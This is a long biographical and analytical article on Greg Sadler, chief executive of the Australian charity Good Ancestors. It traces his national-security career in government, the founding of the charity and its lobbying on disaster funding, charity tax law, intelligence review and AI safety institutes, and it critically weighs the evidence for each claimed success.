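# Greg Sadler: from Australian public servant to chief executive of Good Ancestors

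## Fifteen years in government: departments, security work and a minister's office

Greg Sadler is the chief executive of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that lobbies governments for policies against catastrophic risks such as pandemics and dangerous failures of artificial intelligence. Good Ancestors estimates on a fundraising page that about 80 per cent of its effort goes into AI safety. Before moving into advocacy, Sadler worked for the Australian government for about fifteen years, mostly on national security.

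Sadler was a public servant in the Australian Public Service (APS), the politically neutral civil service that staffs Australia's federal departments. He was also a ministerial adviser. Advisers are political staff in a minister's office and have a different employer from the department's public servants.

The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "effective altruism" also recur throughout Sadler's career. A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could kill or harm people worldwide. Examples in *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks*, a briefing for national policymakers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, include climate tipping points, mass loss of biodiversity and the malicious or accidental misuse of AI. Sadler and a co-author added nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and space weather in an October 2023 article in The Strategist, *Putting global catastrophic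 risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The Center for Global Development's *The UK as an Effective Altruist* explains that this good is impartial, so a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbour's.

In a submission on disaster planning to the Department of Home Affairs, Good Ancestors Policy made a mostly arithmetical case for ranking rare disasters above common ones. It calculated each disaster's expected harm by multiplying the chance of it happening in a given year by the number of people it would kill. Bushfires come to 7.5 Australian lives a year and floods to 16. Pandemics come to about 190, because COVID-19 and the Spanish flu killed an average of 19,000 Australians each and Good Ancestors assumes one such pandemic a century. Estimates for nuclear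 war range from 7,000 to 156,000 lives a year, depending on the assumed likelihood of war and how much Australia's remoteness would help. Good Ancestors calls the exercise a sketch, accurate perhaps to an order of magnitude, and the nuclear figure depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The comparison between pandemics and bushfires is more reliable because it uses recorded deaths, though from only two pandemics, and the gap is a factor of 25.

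### Degrees and departments

According to his biographical notes, Sadler has degrees in arts and law from the Australian National University in Canberra, with a major in philosophy. The notes also list work in three departments: the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which advises the prime minister and coordinates policy across the government; the Department of Home Affairs, which handles much of domestic security; and the Attorney-General's Department, the government's legal department. His teams gave legal advice, developed policy and assessed risks.

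Sadler's own summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Greg S, is shorter. He mentions the Prime Minister's Department and his post with the Home Affairs Minister, but not the Attorney-General's Department.

His biographies differ slightly on the subjects he worked on. Good Ancestors gives the longest list: catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism. The speaker note for EAGxAustralia's 2023 panel *Effective policy in Australia* lists catastrophic risk, counter-terrorism and cyber security. The 2026 author note under Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* includes disaster planning and the assessment of foreign interference risks, which the other two omit. The lists don't conflict, but speaker and author notes usually come from the person they describe, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

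Good Ancestors and the conference organisers both describe the positions as "senior" but give no job title, grade or dates. In the APS, "senior" can refer specifically to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of officials, but an official well below that tier can also hold a responsible job. The biographies don't make clear which sense applies to Sadler. No staff directory, press profile or witness list from Hansard, the official record of parliament, has surfaced with the missing details. This is unremarkable for a policy official, because departments generally send their most senior people to answer questions in parliament, and the staff who write the briefs don't appear in the transcript.

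### What the security work involved

Counter-terrorism work in a policy department is largely coordination, because the states and the Commonwealth have their own police forces and the intelligence agencies have their own chains of command. The Department of Home Affairs' profile *Brendan Dowling* describes the job of Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, which Dowling took up in May 2026, as spanning federal, state and territory law enforcement, intelligence, policy agencies and the community. Sadler would have worked somewhere under a similar structure, though his level and dates are unknown.

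Good Ancestors says Sadler's counter-terrorism work included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. This is where ordinary security work comes closest to global catastrophic risk, because a contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical weapon, can keep spreading beyond the place attacked. He returned to the subject in a 2023 article for The Strategist, proposing that the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security agency, track whether AI and biotechnology were making terrorists more capable.

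Home Affairs handles cyber security together with critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would quickly hurt everyone else. According to the Australian Cyber Conference's *Hamish Hansford* (2024), the deputy secretary in charge led policy on both and managed the regulator for 11 infrastructure sectors, including transport and telecommunications security.

The daily work, less dramatic than the titles suggest, consists of drafting obligations, persuading companies to accept them and rehearsing for failures. *23 October Senate Estimates* (2023), a Department of Home Affairs statement to a Senate committee, describes a risk management programme for infrastructure operators that had begun that August after six months of talks with industry. More than 50 operators had sent in voluntary reports. The government had declared another 87 "Systems of National Significance", and officials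 were working with 168 such systems on incident plans and exercises. Sadler had left government by then, so these figures illustrate the field rather than his own record.

The same statement includes an example of work on foreign interference, which is one state's covert or coercive meddling in another's affairs. In 2023 parliament passed a law to end the Russian government's lease on a site in Yarralumla, a Canberra suburb with many embassies. Two Home Affairs teams, one for countering foreign interference and one for legal matters, led the work, which required judging what the site could be used for and finding a legally sound way to take it back. Sadler's reported mix of risk assessment, policy and legal advice would suit such a task, but nothing connects him with this one.

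In the article that Open Forum republished, Sadler and Emily Grundy, a policy officer at Good Ancestors, describe how the Australian government decides in advance who will be in charge in a disaster. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sorts crises by type of hazard and gives each type a leader, coordination arrangements and a national plan. It defines a cyber incident, for example, as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. In such an incident, the cyber security minister leads, Home Affairs coordinates, and officials work from the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The National Coordination Mechanism can convene infrastructure operators at short notice because officials have already built the relationships. The National Emergency Management Agency runs exercises to test the arrangements.

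The article reads as though it was written by someone who has sat in these meetings. This supports the biography only weakly, since a diligent outsider could learn the same framework from public documents.

The COVID-19 role is the vaguest item on the list. Good Ancestors says only that Sadler held a senior position relating to Australia's response, which ranged from closing international borders to supplying vaccines and involved officials from across the government. The biographies contain no detail on whether he worked on borders, coordination with the states or something else.

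There is some reason to think that Sadler was already interested in catastrophic risk during his security career, or at least that the idea was circulating around him. In October 2020 Michael Pezzullo, then the head of Home Affairs, gave what he called an "apocalyptic" list of risks to the country. The Diplomat's *Can Apocalypse Be Dealt With* (2020) reported that the list included pandemics, geomagnetic storms, the permanent loss of natural diversity, AI and synthetic biology. Pezzullo also suggested that, for the moment, handwashing mattered more to Australia's security than any weapon in its arsenal. His list overlaps heavily with the one Good Ancestors uses now. This does not show that either man influenced the other, but it does show that an official in that department could have worked on catastrophic risks without being thought eccentric.

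### The minister's office

A public servant works for whichever party is in power and is supposed to tell it things it may not want to hear. Good Ancestors Policy argues for a strong version of this role in its submission to Home Affairs. It says that voters, politicians and the media all focus on the disasters they remember, and that the public service should counter this by following the evidence and giving "frank and fearless advice" about the long term.

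An adviser receives that advice as a brief from the department, reads it with the minister's interests in mind, considers how it could hurt the minister politically, and helps decide what reaches the minister's desk and in what form. Advisers also meet many of the people who want something from the minister. The position has a recognised place in the hierarchy. The page *Sarah McNamara* on the Victorian Government's lobbyist website groups senior advisers with chiefs of staff and other advisers in a minister's "private office".

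Sadler says he was a senior adviser to the Home Affairs Minister, and Good Ancestors calls the job "senior political adviser". Neither names the minister or says when he held the job, and no independent record that does has turned up. Several ministers have held the portfolio, so the title alone doesn't identify which one he worked for. This omission matters more than the missing dates in his departmental career because an adviser, unlike a nonpartisan public servant, serves a particular politician, and anyone judging Sadler's political connections would want to know who that was.

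The adviser's post also helps to explain why accounts of the length of Sadler's career differ. One biography gives him "over 10 years" in the APS. Good Ancestors gives him a 15-year career in the public service, and Sadler himself counts about fifteen years in the "national security community". Both longer figures explicitly include the minister's office. Strictly, an adviser is not a member of the APS, so the Good Ancestors wording is loose. Without the adviser's post, the fifteen years could well come to "over 10".

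That reading is probably right, but the evidence is not enough to confirm it. The shorter biography may have been written earlier, and fifteen years is in any case more than ten. Sadler's forum profile lists his career stage as "Working (6-15 years)", which fits either number. Nobody can subtract the time spent in the adviser's post until its dates are known. The terms also differ, since "national security community" describes a field of work, while "public service" refers to an employer, the APS.

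In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sadler, posting as Greg S, recalled that well-coordinated campaigns by global charities had targeted him both as a public servant and as a ministerial adviser. He wrote that these charities were extremely good at getting their way, and that the example he usually thought of was Save the Children. It had access to the leaders of dozens of countries and could drive agreements through international bodies. Yet it seemed to him to have fewer people and less money than the effective altruism movement, though he said this was hard to know.

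Parts of this are doubtful. It is awkward to compare a loose movement of donors and volunteers with Save the Children, one of the largest charities in the world, which has thousands of paid staff. Sadler's evidence of the charity's influence is the Declaration on the Rights of the Child, which the United Nations adopted in 1959, so he could not have seen the lobbying for it himself. He names no campaign that he encountered in his own work and no decision that changed as a result.

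But the lesson he drew does not depend on the head count. Sadler was arguing with people who wanted effective altruist groups to stay small and separate, partly so that a scandal in one would not damage the rest. He thought this would waste their influence. He argued that governments have most of the power to act on nearly every problem the movement cares about, and that many countries could each pay for all the insecticide-treated bed nets the world still lacks. When another commenter doubted that such causes could win enough public support, Sadler replied that niche interest groups get what they want from governments all the time without it. He accepted that closer coordination carried risks, but wrote that he would rather manage them and have the movement become a serious player in global policy.

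## Leaving government and starting Good Ancestors, 2021 to 2023

By November 2022 Sadler had left government and was leading the policy arm of the Good Ancestors Project, a new body that supported effective altruist work in Australia. The exact date of his departure is unknown. The policy work began before he took charge of it, and several people could be credited with starting it.

### Who founded what

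In late 2021 the blog Astral Codex Ten announced the first round of its grants programme, ACX Grants. One grant was for lobbying in Australia on biosecurity and "existential safety" (protection against threats to humanity's survival). It went to Nathan Ashby, a veteran lobbyist and prolific commenter on the blog, according to the blog's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. The money was for exploring whether to start an organisation.

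A year later Ashby, Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings had founded the Institute for Effective Policy. According to a November 2022 progress report, which survives in *Nathan Ashby*, an index page of extracts from the blog, the institute was trying to amend a bill on disaster funding and helping to build a more unified effective altruist policy community in Australia. The blog's author, who was rating grants out of ten, gave this one a question mark.

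The Good Ancestors Project existed by then. Bradley Tjandra, a former consulting actuary, managed its shared office in Sydney. Tjandra and Nathan Sherburn, who had earlier co-founded a start-up, co-founded its operations arm, which offered fiscal sponsorship, meaning it received grant money and employed people for projects that had no legal entity of their own. Sadler was the only person listed under the policy arm. Its stated aim was to develop and promote Australian policies based on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a major moral priority.

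How Ashby's institute became part of Good Ancestors is hard to reconstruct. Astral Codex Ten calls them the same organisation "after a change in name and leadership", and a later extract in the index adds "it's complicated". The 2024 grant announcement on Manifund, a charity funding platform that now helps to run ACX Grants, says that Ashby recommended "his colleague Greg Sadler" to continue the work, which suggests an amicable handover. But no date or merger document has turned up, and a funder has some reason to present a charity it is proud of as the direct result of its first grant. The blog calls Good Ancestors the organisation "we founded", a description that omits Sherburn and Tjandra.

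CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026) and *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026), which reproduce data from the charity register, show two legally separate companies. They have two directors in common, but their 2023 accounts look very different.

| 2023 | Good Ancestors Policy Ltd | The Good Ancestors Project Ltd |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $695,000 | $1.3 million |
| Of which donations | $27,000 | $1.3 million |
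| Expenses | $146,000 | $1.3 million |
| Result | $549,000 surplus | $3,246 deficit |
| Full-time-equivalent staff | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 1 |

The Project company spent almost exactly what it received in donations, as expected of a fiscal sponsor. Its registered beneficiaries are "other charities". It still exists, and its listed website is now the Wollemi Foundation's, so it has probably changed its trading name. Sadler runs the Policy company as Good Ancestors.

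CivicGraph doesn't list registration dates, but the business numbers suggest which company is older. An Australian company's business number ends in its company number, and the regulator issues company numbers in roughly ascending order. The Project's company number is lower, so it is probably the older company. The policy arm had its own company by the 2023 financial year, and may have had one while it still shared a name with the office and the operations arm.

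"Founder" is therefore too strong a word for Sadler without qualification. Ashby won the first grant and started the first policy group with Erickson and Pennings, while Sherburn and Tjandra co-founded the operations side of the Good Ancestors Project. Sadler is the earliest recorded leader of the policy arm, so he is a founding figure of the present charity but not the sole originator of its work. Good Ancestors accurately calls him its chief executive.

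In 2023 a donor on Manifund gave Good Ancestors $5,000, the last of a budget for grants to other people's projects, while thinking it "reasonably likely" that the organisation would shut down anyway. The donor argued that Australian policy was undervalued because most funders were in Britain and the United States, and that fewer people are needed to change policy in a small country. Chelsea Liang, who had worked at Good Ancestors, had offered plain tobacco packaging as an example of a policy that spread. It began in Australia, and more than 20 countries have since adopted it. The donor also thought it mattered that Sadler evidently expected to achieve more outside the civil service.

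The donor also had doubts, calling Australian policy advocacy more speculative than direct research on catastrophic risk. The donor disclosed that Liang was a friend and that Sadler had once advised on the donor's vaccine project. The tobacco example shows that other governments copy Australia, but not that a charity with one paid employee could produce something worth copying. Still, the charity finished 2023 with a surplus of more than half a million dollars, so either larger sums arrived after the donor wrote or the danger was smaller than it looked. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, also recommended a grant of 46,140 Australian dollars for Liang to work on biosecurity policy as an employee of Good Ancestors Policy.

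### Why lobbying, and why together

According to his own profiles, Sadler was secretary of Effective Altruism Australia, the effective altruism movement's national charity, by November 2022, and he founded its environment fund, Effective Altruism Australia: Environment. In 2025, Good Ancestors still listed Effective Altruism Australia among the charities whose boards or advisory boards he sat on.

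Sadler chose lobbying because he believed governments have most of the power to bring about change. He wanted effective altruists to lobby through a few large organisations for a more practical reason, which he gave in forum discussions while managing a small organisation himself. If ten groups each got a grant to hire one researcher for six months, each would have to find someone willing to take a short contract, and its work would stop if that person fell ill or left. One organisation with the same money could employ five or six people for a year and move them between projects when someone left or a job became urgent.

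He also thought that groups gained from sharing a reputation, because a movement that can point to several achievements is more likely to be heard when it asks a government for something else. Groups that distance themselves from the movement lose that advantage. He said he would keep associating his own work with effective altruism so that others could benefit from any good it did. He preferred that funders pool their Australian money in one or a few top-level organisations and agree priorities with the boards.

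Others in these discussions disagreed, partly because they feared that scandals would spread. One commenter thought funders could solve the staffing problem without mergers, and Sadler accepted that there were ways to do it. Sadler understood another participant's post to mean that effective altruism was mainly an intellectual project, while he thought ideas mattered chiefly for the practical action they led to.

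Sadler's staffing argument is the weaker one, since longer grants would give a small group most of the same security. His argument about reputation is harder to answer, but officials who remember a movement's achievements will also remember its scandals. Sadler also had an interest in the outcome, because pooled Australian funding would probably have gone to organisations like the ones he helped to run.

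Good Ancestors put a version of this into practice. In 2022 its policy arm said that advocacy needed a "centralised and enduring brand", and set out to bring researchers and advocates together under one. That may be partly why Ashby's institute did not keep a separate name. Sadler also told forum readers that one person could have a surprising effect on policy with the right information, contact and timing, and offered to introduce people to his contacts in the public service. This approach differs from building a central brand and is closer to how a charity with one employee has to operate.

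### The Disaster Ready Fund

The first campaign was about a government fund for natural disasters. Since 2019 the Emergency Response Fund had been able to spend up to $150 million a year on recovery and another $50 million on reducing future damage. Before the 2022 election, Labor had promised to spend the whole amount on prevention. Satherley (2022) explained in *Emergency Response Fund Amendment (Disaster Ready Fund) Bill 2022*, a Parliamentary Library briefing, that the government's bill would rename the fund and, without adding new money, devote the full $200 million to preparing for natural disasters from July 2023.

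The bill had wide support among those who expected to benefit from the fund. Satherley quoted the insurance industry, which had long wanted more spending before disasters and less after them, and Queensland's councils, which hoped for flood levees, sea walls and cyclone shelters. The Senate sent the bill to a committee on 7 September 2022, and the public had a month to make submissions (Parliament of Australia, 2022).

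The Good Ancestors Project's *Disaster ready fund* summarises its submission, which argued that governments had historically neglected catastrophic disasters and asked for the bill to account for them explicitly. Ashby's institute was seeking an amendment to the same bill to include longer-term risks. According to the blog's progress report, the institute's work on catastrophic risks also earned it an invitation to a national summit on resilience.

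The committee held a public hearing in Canberra on 18 October and reported on 16 November. One of the key issues in the Senate Finance and Public Administration Committee's *Emergency Response Fund Amendment (Disaster Ready Fund) Bill 2022 [Provisions]* (2022) was how to prioritise and allocate the money. Coalition and Greens senators attached their own comments.

The bill became law on 29 November. Item 71A of Parliament of Australia's *Emergency Response Fund Amendment (Disaster Ready Fund) Act 2022* (2022) requires the minister to publish an annual report on the grants and to commission an independent review of them within five years. The item's number suggests that somebody added it after the original drafting. It partly addresses Satherley's complaint that ministers could spend large sums with little guidance or scrutiny. But neither the list of matters for the review nor the Act's new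 definitions include catastrophic hazards, so any success Good Ancestors had was probably in the rules for grants.

In a 2025 funding appeal, Good Ancestors wrote that it had persuaded the government to change the rules of "a fund" so that grants could tackle global catastrophic risks. It didn't name the fund, but it probably meant the Disaster Ready Fund. In its earlier submission to Home Affairs, Good Ancestors Policy had said that catastrophic natural hazards were in scope for that fund. Both statements come from the organisation that would get the credit. The old fund was also already meant for disasters with a "significant or catastrophic impact", according to 2019 wording quoted by Satherley, although that could describe a flood rather than the global risks Good Ancestors had in mind.

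Even if the claim is right, the success was limited. The fund covers only natural hazards, and Good Ancestors complained that this arbitrarily excluded pandemics. The fund also excludes nuclear war and AI, so the hazards Good Ancestors ranked highest remained ineligible.

Some large natural hazards did qualify. Good Ancestors estimated that a volcanic eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 happens about once every 625 years and could starve 26,000 Australians by disrupting the world's food supply. That averages 42 deaths a year, more than five times its figure for bushfires. Severe space weather, which can damage power grids, would presumably also count as a natural hazard.

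However, none of the first-round grants targeted a catastrophic hazard, according to the same submission, and about half the funding went specifically to bushfires. In 2026, when the fund was in its fourth round, the National Emergency Management Agency's *DRF First Nations Factsheet* (2026) still suggested projects about floods, fires and severe weather. The factsheet is for only one group of applicants, so it can't settle what the fund will pay for, but it gives no sign of a change in direction.

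Good Ancestors saw this neglect as an opportunity. It argued that new money buys less where governments have already spent heavily, because the best projects have been funded, and that the best project in a neglected area may still be available and might be more than 1,000 times better value. The reasoning about diminishing returns is sound, but the multiplier is much less certain because it assumes that somebody has a workable project to propose. A council that knows how to build a levee may not know how to prepare for a volcanic winter. Opening the fund to such hazards removed one obstacle, but applicants still had to propose projects.

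### Changing the charity laws

Good Ancestors next targeted a tax rule that affected its own income. Australian donors can deduct gifts to many charities from their taxable income, but they could not deduct gifts to charities working to prevent catastrophic disasters or advocating for animal welfare. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was reviewing the charity laws, and its draft report recommended extending deductions to both kinds of charity.

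Effective altruists then tried to keep the recommendation from being dropped. They organised an event at the University of Queensland where people could use prepared materials to write a submission before the deadline of 9 February 2024. Sadler told people elsewhere that similar events would follow around the country. As an official, he had seen this kind of coordinated campaign from the government's side.

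Good Ancestors says that it "secured" the recommendations on animal welfare and catastrophic risk. In its 2024 grant announcement, the Astral Codex Ten programme credited Ashby and his team, listing charitable tax deductions among their "significant victories". The draft did contain what the campaigners wanted, which is better evidence of their influence than there is for the disaster fund. But the commission was examining the whole system and would have heard the same complaint from many charities, so Good Ancestors' share of the credit is unknown. A recommendation also does not change the law, and in the same 2025 appeal Good Ancestors still named the charity laws as a reason why its work was hard to fund.

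### Asking the intelligence agencies to look

In October 2023 Sadler and a co-author argued in The Strategist that Australia's intelligence agencies should pay attention to global catastrophic risk. The government had just begun an independent review of its ten intelligence agencies. One of the review's tasks was to judge how ready they were for a regional crisis or conflict, and Sadler and his co-author wanted it to give special attention to global catastrophes as well.

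The article based its case on estimates that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill about five billion people within two years, and that the chance of a nuclear war was around 1 per cent a year, or "roughly a coin toss's chance" by 2100. The arithmetic is right, since a constant 1 per cent annual risk over 77 years adds up to about 54 per cent. But the Good Ancestors submission to Home Affairs, from around the same time, had described 0.1 per cent as the more commonly held estimate. At that rate the chance by 2100 is about 7 per cent, which is much lower but still alarming, and arguably enough for the article's purpose.

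The other figures were an 8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a hundred million people by 2050, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophic climate change. The climate estimate has no time limit, which makes it hard to compare with other estimates.

There was better evidence for the article's claim that Australia, unlike many of its peers, had no robust national risk assessment. Good Ancestors Policy told Home Affairs that about 90 per cent of the 35 countries in a 2016 survey, mostly members of the OECD group of richer economies, had one. Its own review of Australian state and territory risk registers found 31 different risks, of which only bushfire, earthquake, flood and storm appeared in every register.

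The main proposal was a small change to the law governing the Office of National Intelligence (ONI), which coordinates Australia's other intelligence agencies and prepares assessments for the government. Section 7 of the 2018 Act sets out ONI's duties and does not mention catastrophic risk. The article suggested adding a reference to "global catastrophic risk that would threaten Australia's survival, security and prosperity", so that short-term demands could not displace work on the subject.

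ONI could presumably have studied these risks without new words in the Act, since their omission from its list of duties did not prohibit the work. The submission seems to allow for this, because it offered the review the easier option of finding that the subject was already within the agencies' scope. It also called for a dedicated ONI team, a recurring national assessment and a working group with Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Early subjects would include geomagnetic storms, engineered pathogens and the effect of AI on nuclear stability. The submission still treated AI as one hazard among several, although Sadler had already worked intensively on an open letter on AI safety that year.

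No evidence has surfaced that the review adopted the proposal or that parliament has added the words to section 7.

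## Becoming a public voice on AI safety, 2023 to mid-2025

AI became Sadler's main public subject through a government consultation. In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose minister was Ed Husic, published a discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI" and invited comments until 26 July. Good Ancestors' staff read the government's papers and worried that the government might be disregarding catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit, according to *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity's online account of the campaign.

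### The 2023 letter to Ed Husic

Before the consultation closed, a new group called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Husic. According to the Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the letter asked him to recognise AI's catastrophic and existential risks, address uncertain catastrophic risks alongside known ones, work with other countries on international governance, and support research into AI safety. None of these requests committed Husic to a particular law or sum of money, which made the letter easy to sign but also meant that a minister could agree with it and change very little.

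The group presented the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise. One was Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, who wanted regulation to require transparency from AI companies and thought it unsafe to release increasingly advanced systems before there were tools to analyse and monitor them. Another signatory, the community organiser Yanni Kyriacos, told politicians that the group had called for an AI Commission or a similar body, so its practical suggestions may have gone beyond the four main requests.

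Sadler was the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. In the group's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, he accused Husic of dismissing the possibility of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". He said the signatories were not alarmists and only wanted safety to be considered too. He was alarmed that even the United Nations, a slow and methodical body, had recognised such risks while the Australian government would not.

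He gave interviews to ABC radio in Canberra and nationally, and The Guardian's Australian edition mentioned the group. Some of the other coverage adds little evidence. Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research* follows the release closely and repeats the "darkly negative" remark without the context in which Husic made it.

Australians for AI Safety was closely linked to Good Ancestors from the start. Sadler was the contact on the group's first release, and by 2025 the group was describing itself as an initiative coordinated by Good Ancestors. Good Ancestors says that it "volunteered its support and expertise" to the group, as if to a separate organisation.

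Good Ancestors also helped members of the public write their own submissions, in workshops in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere. The contacts for this work were Sadler and Alexander Saeri, later an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland. About 50 people had attended by the time of the announcement. Around 75 per cent said they were likely to make a submission, and around 70 per cent said they probably wouldn't have done so without the workshop.

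If everyone who expected to write a submission had done so, the workshops would have produced about 37. That would be about 7 per cent of the 510 submissions the consultation received, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). This is a lot for a charity with one paid employee, though people often don't do what they tell an organiser they will.

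In its own submission, which was more specific than the letter, Good Ancestors asked for an Australian laboratory to assess AI models and build safe ones, more AI expertise in government, and a legal system that holds people accountable for harm caused by AI. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), submitted to a state inquiry in October 2023, praised the state government for thinking clearly about AI.

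The campaigners had critics outside government too. A few weeks before the letter, executives and academics had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war?* reported that digital ethicists and researchers called the statement hype that ignored the technology's real dangers. Good Ancestors tried to avoid the dispute by including misinformation, algorithmic bias and scams in its submission. Including them answers the criticism about present harms, but not the worry that a minister with limited time will focus on the most frightening risk.

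The government had its own reasons for going slowly. In its discussion paper, it pointed out that other countries were only beginning to respond to AI, and in different ways. Australia gets much of its AI from abroad, and rules that didn't fit with those overseas could make that AI harder to use.

### The Bletchley summit

A comment under the forum announcement was blunter than anything in the media release. The writer, evidently one of the campaigners and probably Sadler, said it was hard to overstate how "backwards" the government's leadership was on AI safety. The writer thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in international negotiations unless the government changed course.

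Less than four months later, in November 2023, Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, represented Australia at the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The Australian Government signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Either the prediction had been too pessimistic or the government had since changed its position.

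It was later suggested that the campaign may have influenced Australia's position at the summit. The timing fits, and the declaration contained the kind of acknowledgement the letter had asked for. But the United States, Britain and China also signed, and Australia would have needed a strong reason not to, so it might have signed without the campaign.

As evidence, the government's January 2024 interim response to its consultation has the same problem. In it, the government promised action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, which was very different from "darkly negative". But the promise appears in a passage about consistency with the Bletchley Declaration, so the summit alone could explain it. The rest of the response was cautious. The government wanted to leave low-risk uses of AI "largely unimpeded" and avoid unnecessary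 burdens on business.

### Asking for an institute

In 2024 the campaign settled on a more concrete demand, for a government AI safety institute that would test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all moved to create one. In May 2024 Australia joined the Seoul Declaration. According to the campaign, its participants committed to "create or expand" such institutes. The campaigners treated this as a promise that Australia had to keep, although the words they quoted set no date or budget.

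More than 40 Australian AI experts signed a joint submission to a Senate inquiry asking for an AI safety institute. They argued that people too often learn about safety only after something goes wrong, and that this was unacceptable for systems that might match or surpass human abilities. Good Ancestors proposed in a separate submission, summarised in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024), that the institute evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety and work with its counterparts abroad.

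Sadler gave evidence to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Canberra on 16 August 2024. He appeared as chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy and coordinator of Australians for AI Safety, on the same day as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He mainly argued for a government body "on the UK model" to think specifically about the dangers of the next generation of AI systems. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to promote the adoption of AI, which Sadler thought competed with safety.

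This is the usual argument for separating an industry's promoter from its safety inspector, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, asked for a comparison of the Canadian and European AI laws as they might apply in Australia. Good Ancestors supplied it two weeks later with Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests AI models. Harmony's chief executive, Soroush Pour, had also testified. David Pocock, an independent senator, heard what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes and said, "That seems very doable to me."

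Microsoft was also in favour. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the release Australians for AI Safety put out after the hearing, quotes Lee Hickin of Microsoft Asia as seeing value for Australian business and industry in joining the network of institutes. The support is understandable, because an institute that tests models and publishes research but cannot stop a product places few demands on a large company, and fewer than an AI law would.

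The next consultation was about that law. In September 2024 the government published proposals for "mandatory guardrails", legal duties for people who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. The most ambitious option was a new AI Act covering the whole economy. Luke Freeman advertised a two-hour workshop to be held in Sydney on 30 September, four days before submissions closed. Sadler was to explain the proposals and hand out draft materials. The notice quotes Good Ancestors' website as saying that well-governed, safe AI should be governments' "top priority". A year earlier, Sadler had treated AI as one hazard among several in his advice to the intelligence review.

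The committee reported in November 2024 and gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. It recommended an AI Act and said that the list of high-risk uses should explicitly include general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. But none of its 13 recommendations was for a safety institute. Pocock, one of the committee's six senators, quoted Sadler's evidence in his additional comments and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget.

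McGrath and Reynolds, the committee's two members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, were more reluctant to legislate. In their *Dissenting report*, they wrote that an AI Act should be a last resort because it would hold back productivity when growth was already weak. They relied on submissions from the financial, governance and digital industries, which wanted the government to consider first whether it could adapt existing privacy, consumer and company law. This is a reasonable objection to duplicate rules for banks or employers, but it is weaker for the risks that most concerned Sadler, since privacy and consumer law were not written to stop a developer from losing control of a powerful system.

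### The economic argument

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to fund an institute at between $8 million and $50 million a year. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) presented the money as an investment in growth. Good Ancestors argued that Australians were unusually worried about AI, with 69 per cent expressing apprehension, and that distrust was the main thing holding back its use. It said an institute would make AI safer, so people would trust it more and businesses would adopt it faster. It estimated that AI would be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, a range so wide that it must combine very different methods.

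The Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, found a 156 per cent difference in annual economic value between fast and slow adoption. McGrath and Reynolds mention a forecast of up to $115 billion a year. That is 156 per cent more than $45 billion, so these are probably the fast and slow cases, with a gap of $70 billion a year between them. Even at $50 million, the institute would pay for itself by closing less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that gap.

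By this arithmetic the institute looks like a bargain, but only if it would close some of the gap between fast and slow adoption. The Tech Council compared those two scenarios, not countries with and without an institute. The idea that distrust slows adoption has decent support, and the government accepted it in its own discussion paper as a partial explanation for Australia's low use of AI. But evidence that an institute would raise trust is missing, and Good Ancestors' summary gives no example of this happening in Britain or anywhere else.

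An institute could also reduce trust in AI. If it does its job, it will sometimes find that a popular system is dangerous, and publishing this would give people a good reason to trust AI less. In the long run they might trust the systems that passed, but an economic forecast for 2030 leaves little time for that. Surveys that the campaign cited show wide support for regulation, which suggests that Australians want somebody to make companies behave, so a testing body without legal powers may not reassure them.

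Good Ancestors also pointed to the market for checking that AI systems are safe, which it expected to reach $276 billion worldwide by 2030. It argued that Australia's experience with mining safety, aviation and food biosecurity would help the country win some of this business. That is plausible, but the Treasury can't work out Australia's share from the size of the world market.

The submission also gave a better reason for an institute, that a government can't oversee technology it lacks the staff to understand. Good Ancestors presumably aimed the economic case at officials choosing between budget requests, and it may have been useful for that purpose even though its central step was a guess. The institute the government eventually set up has $29.9 million over four years, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. That is about $7.5 million a year, just under the minimum Good Ancestors had requested.

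### Choosing the easier demand

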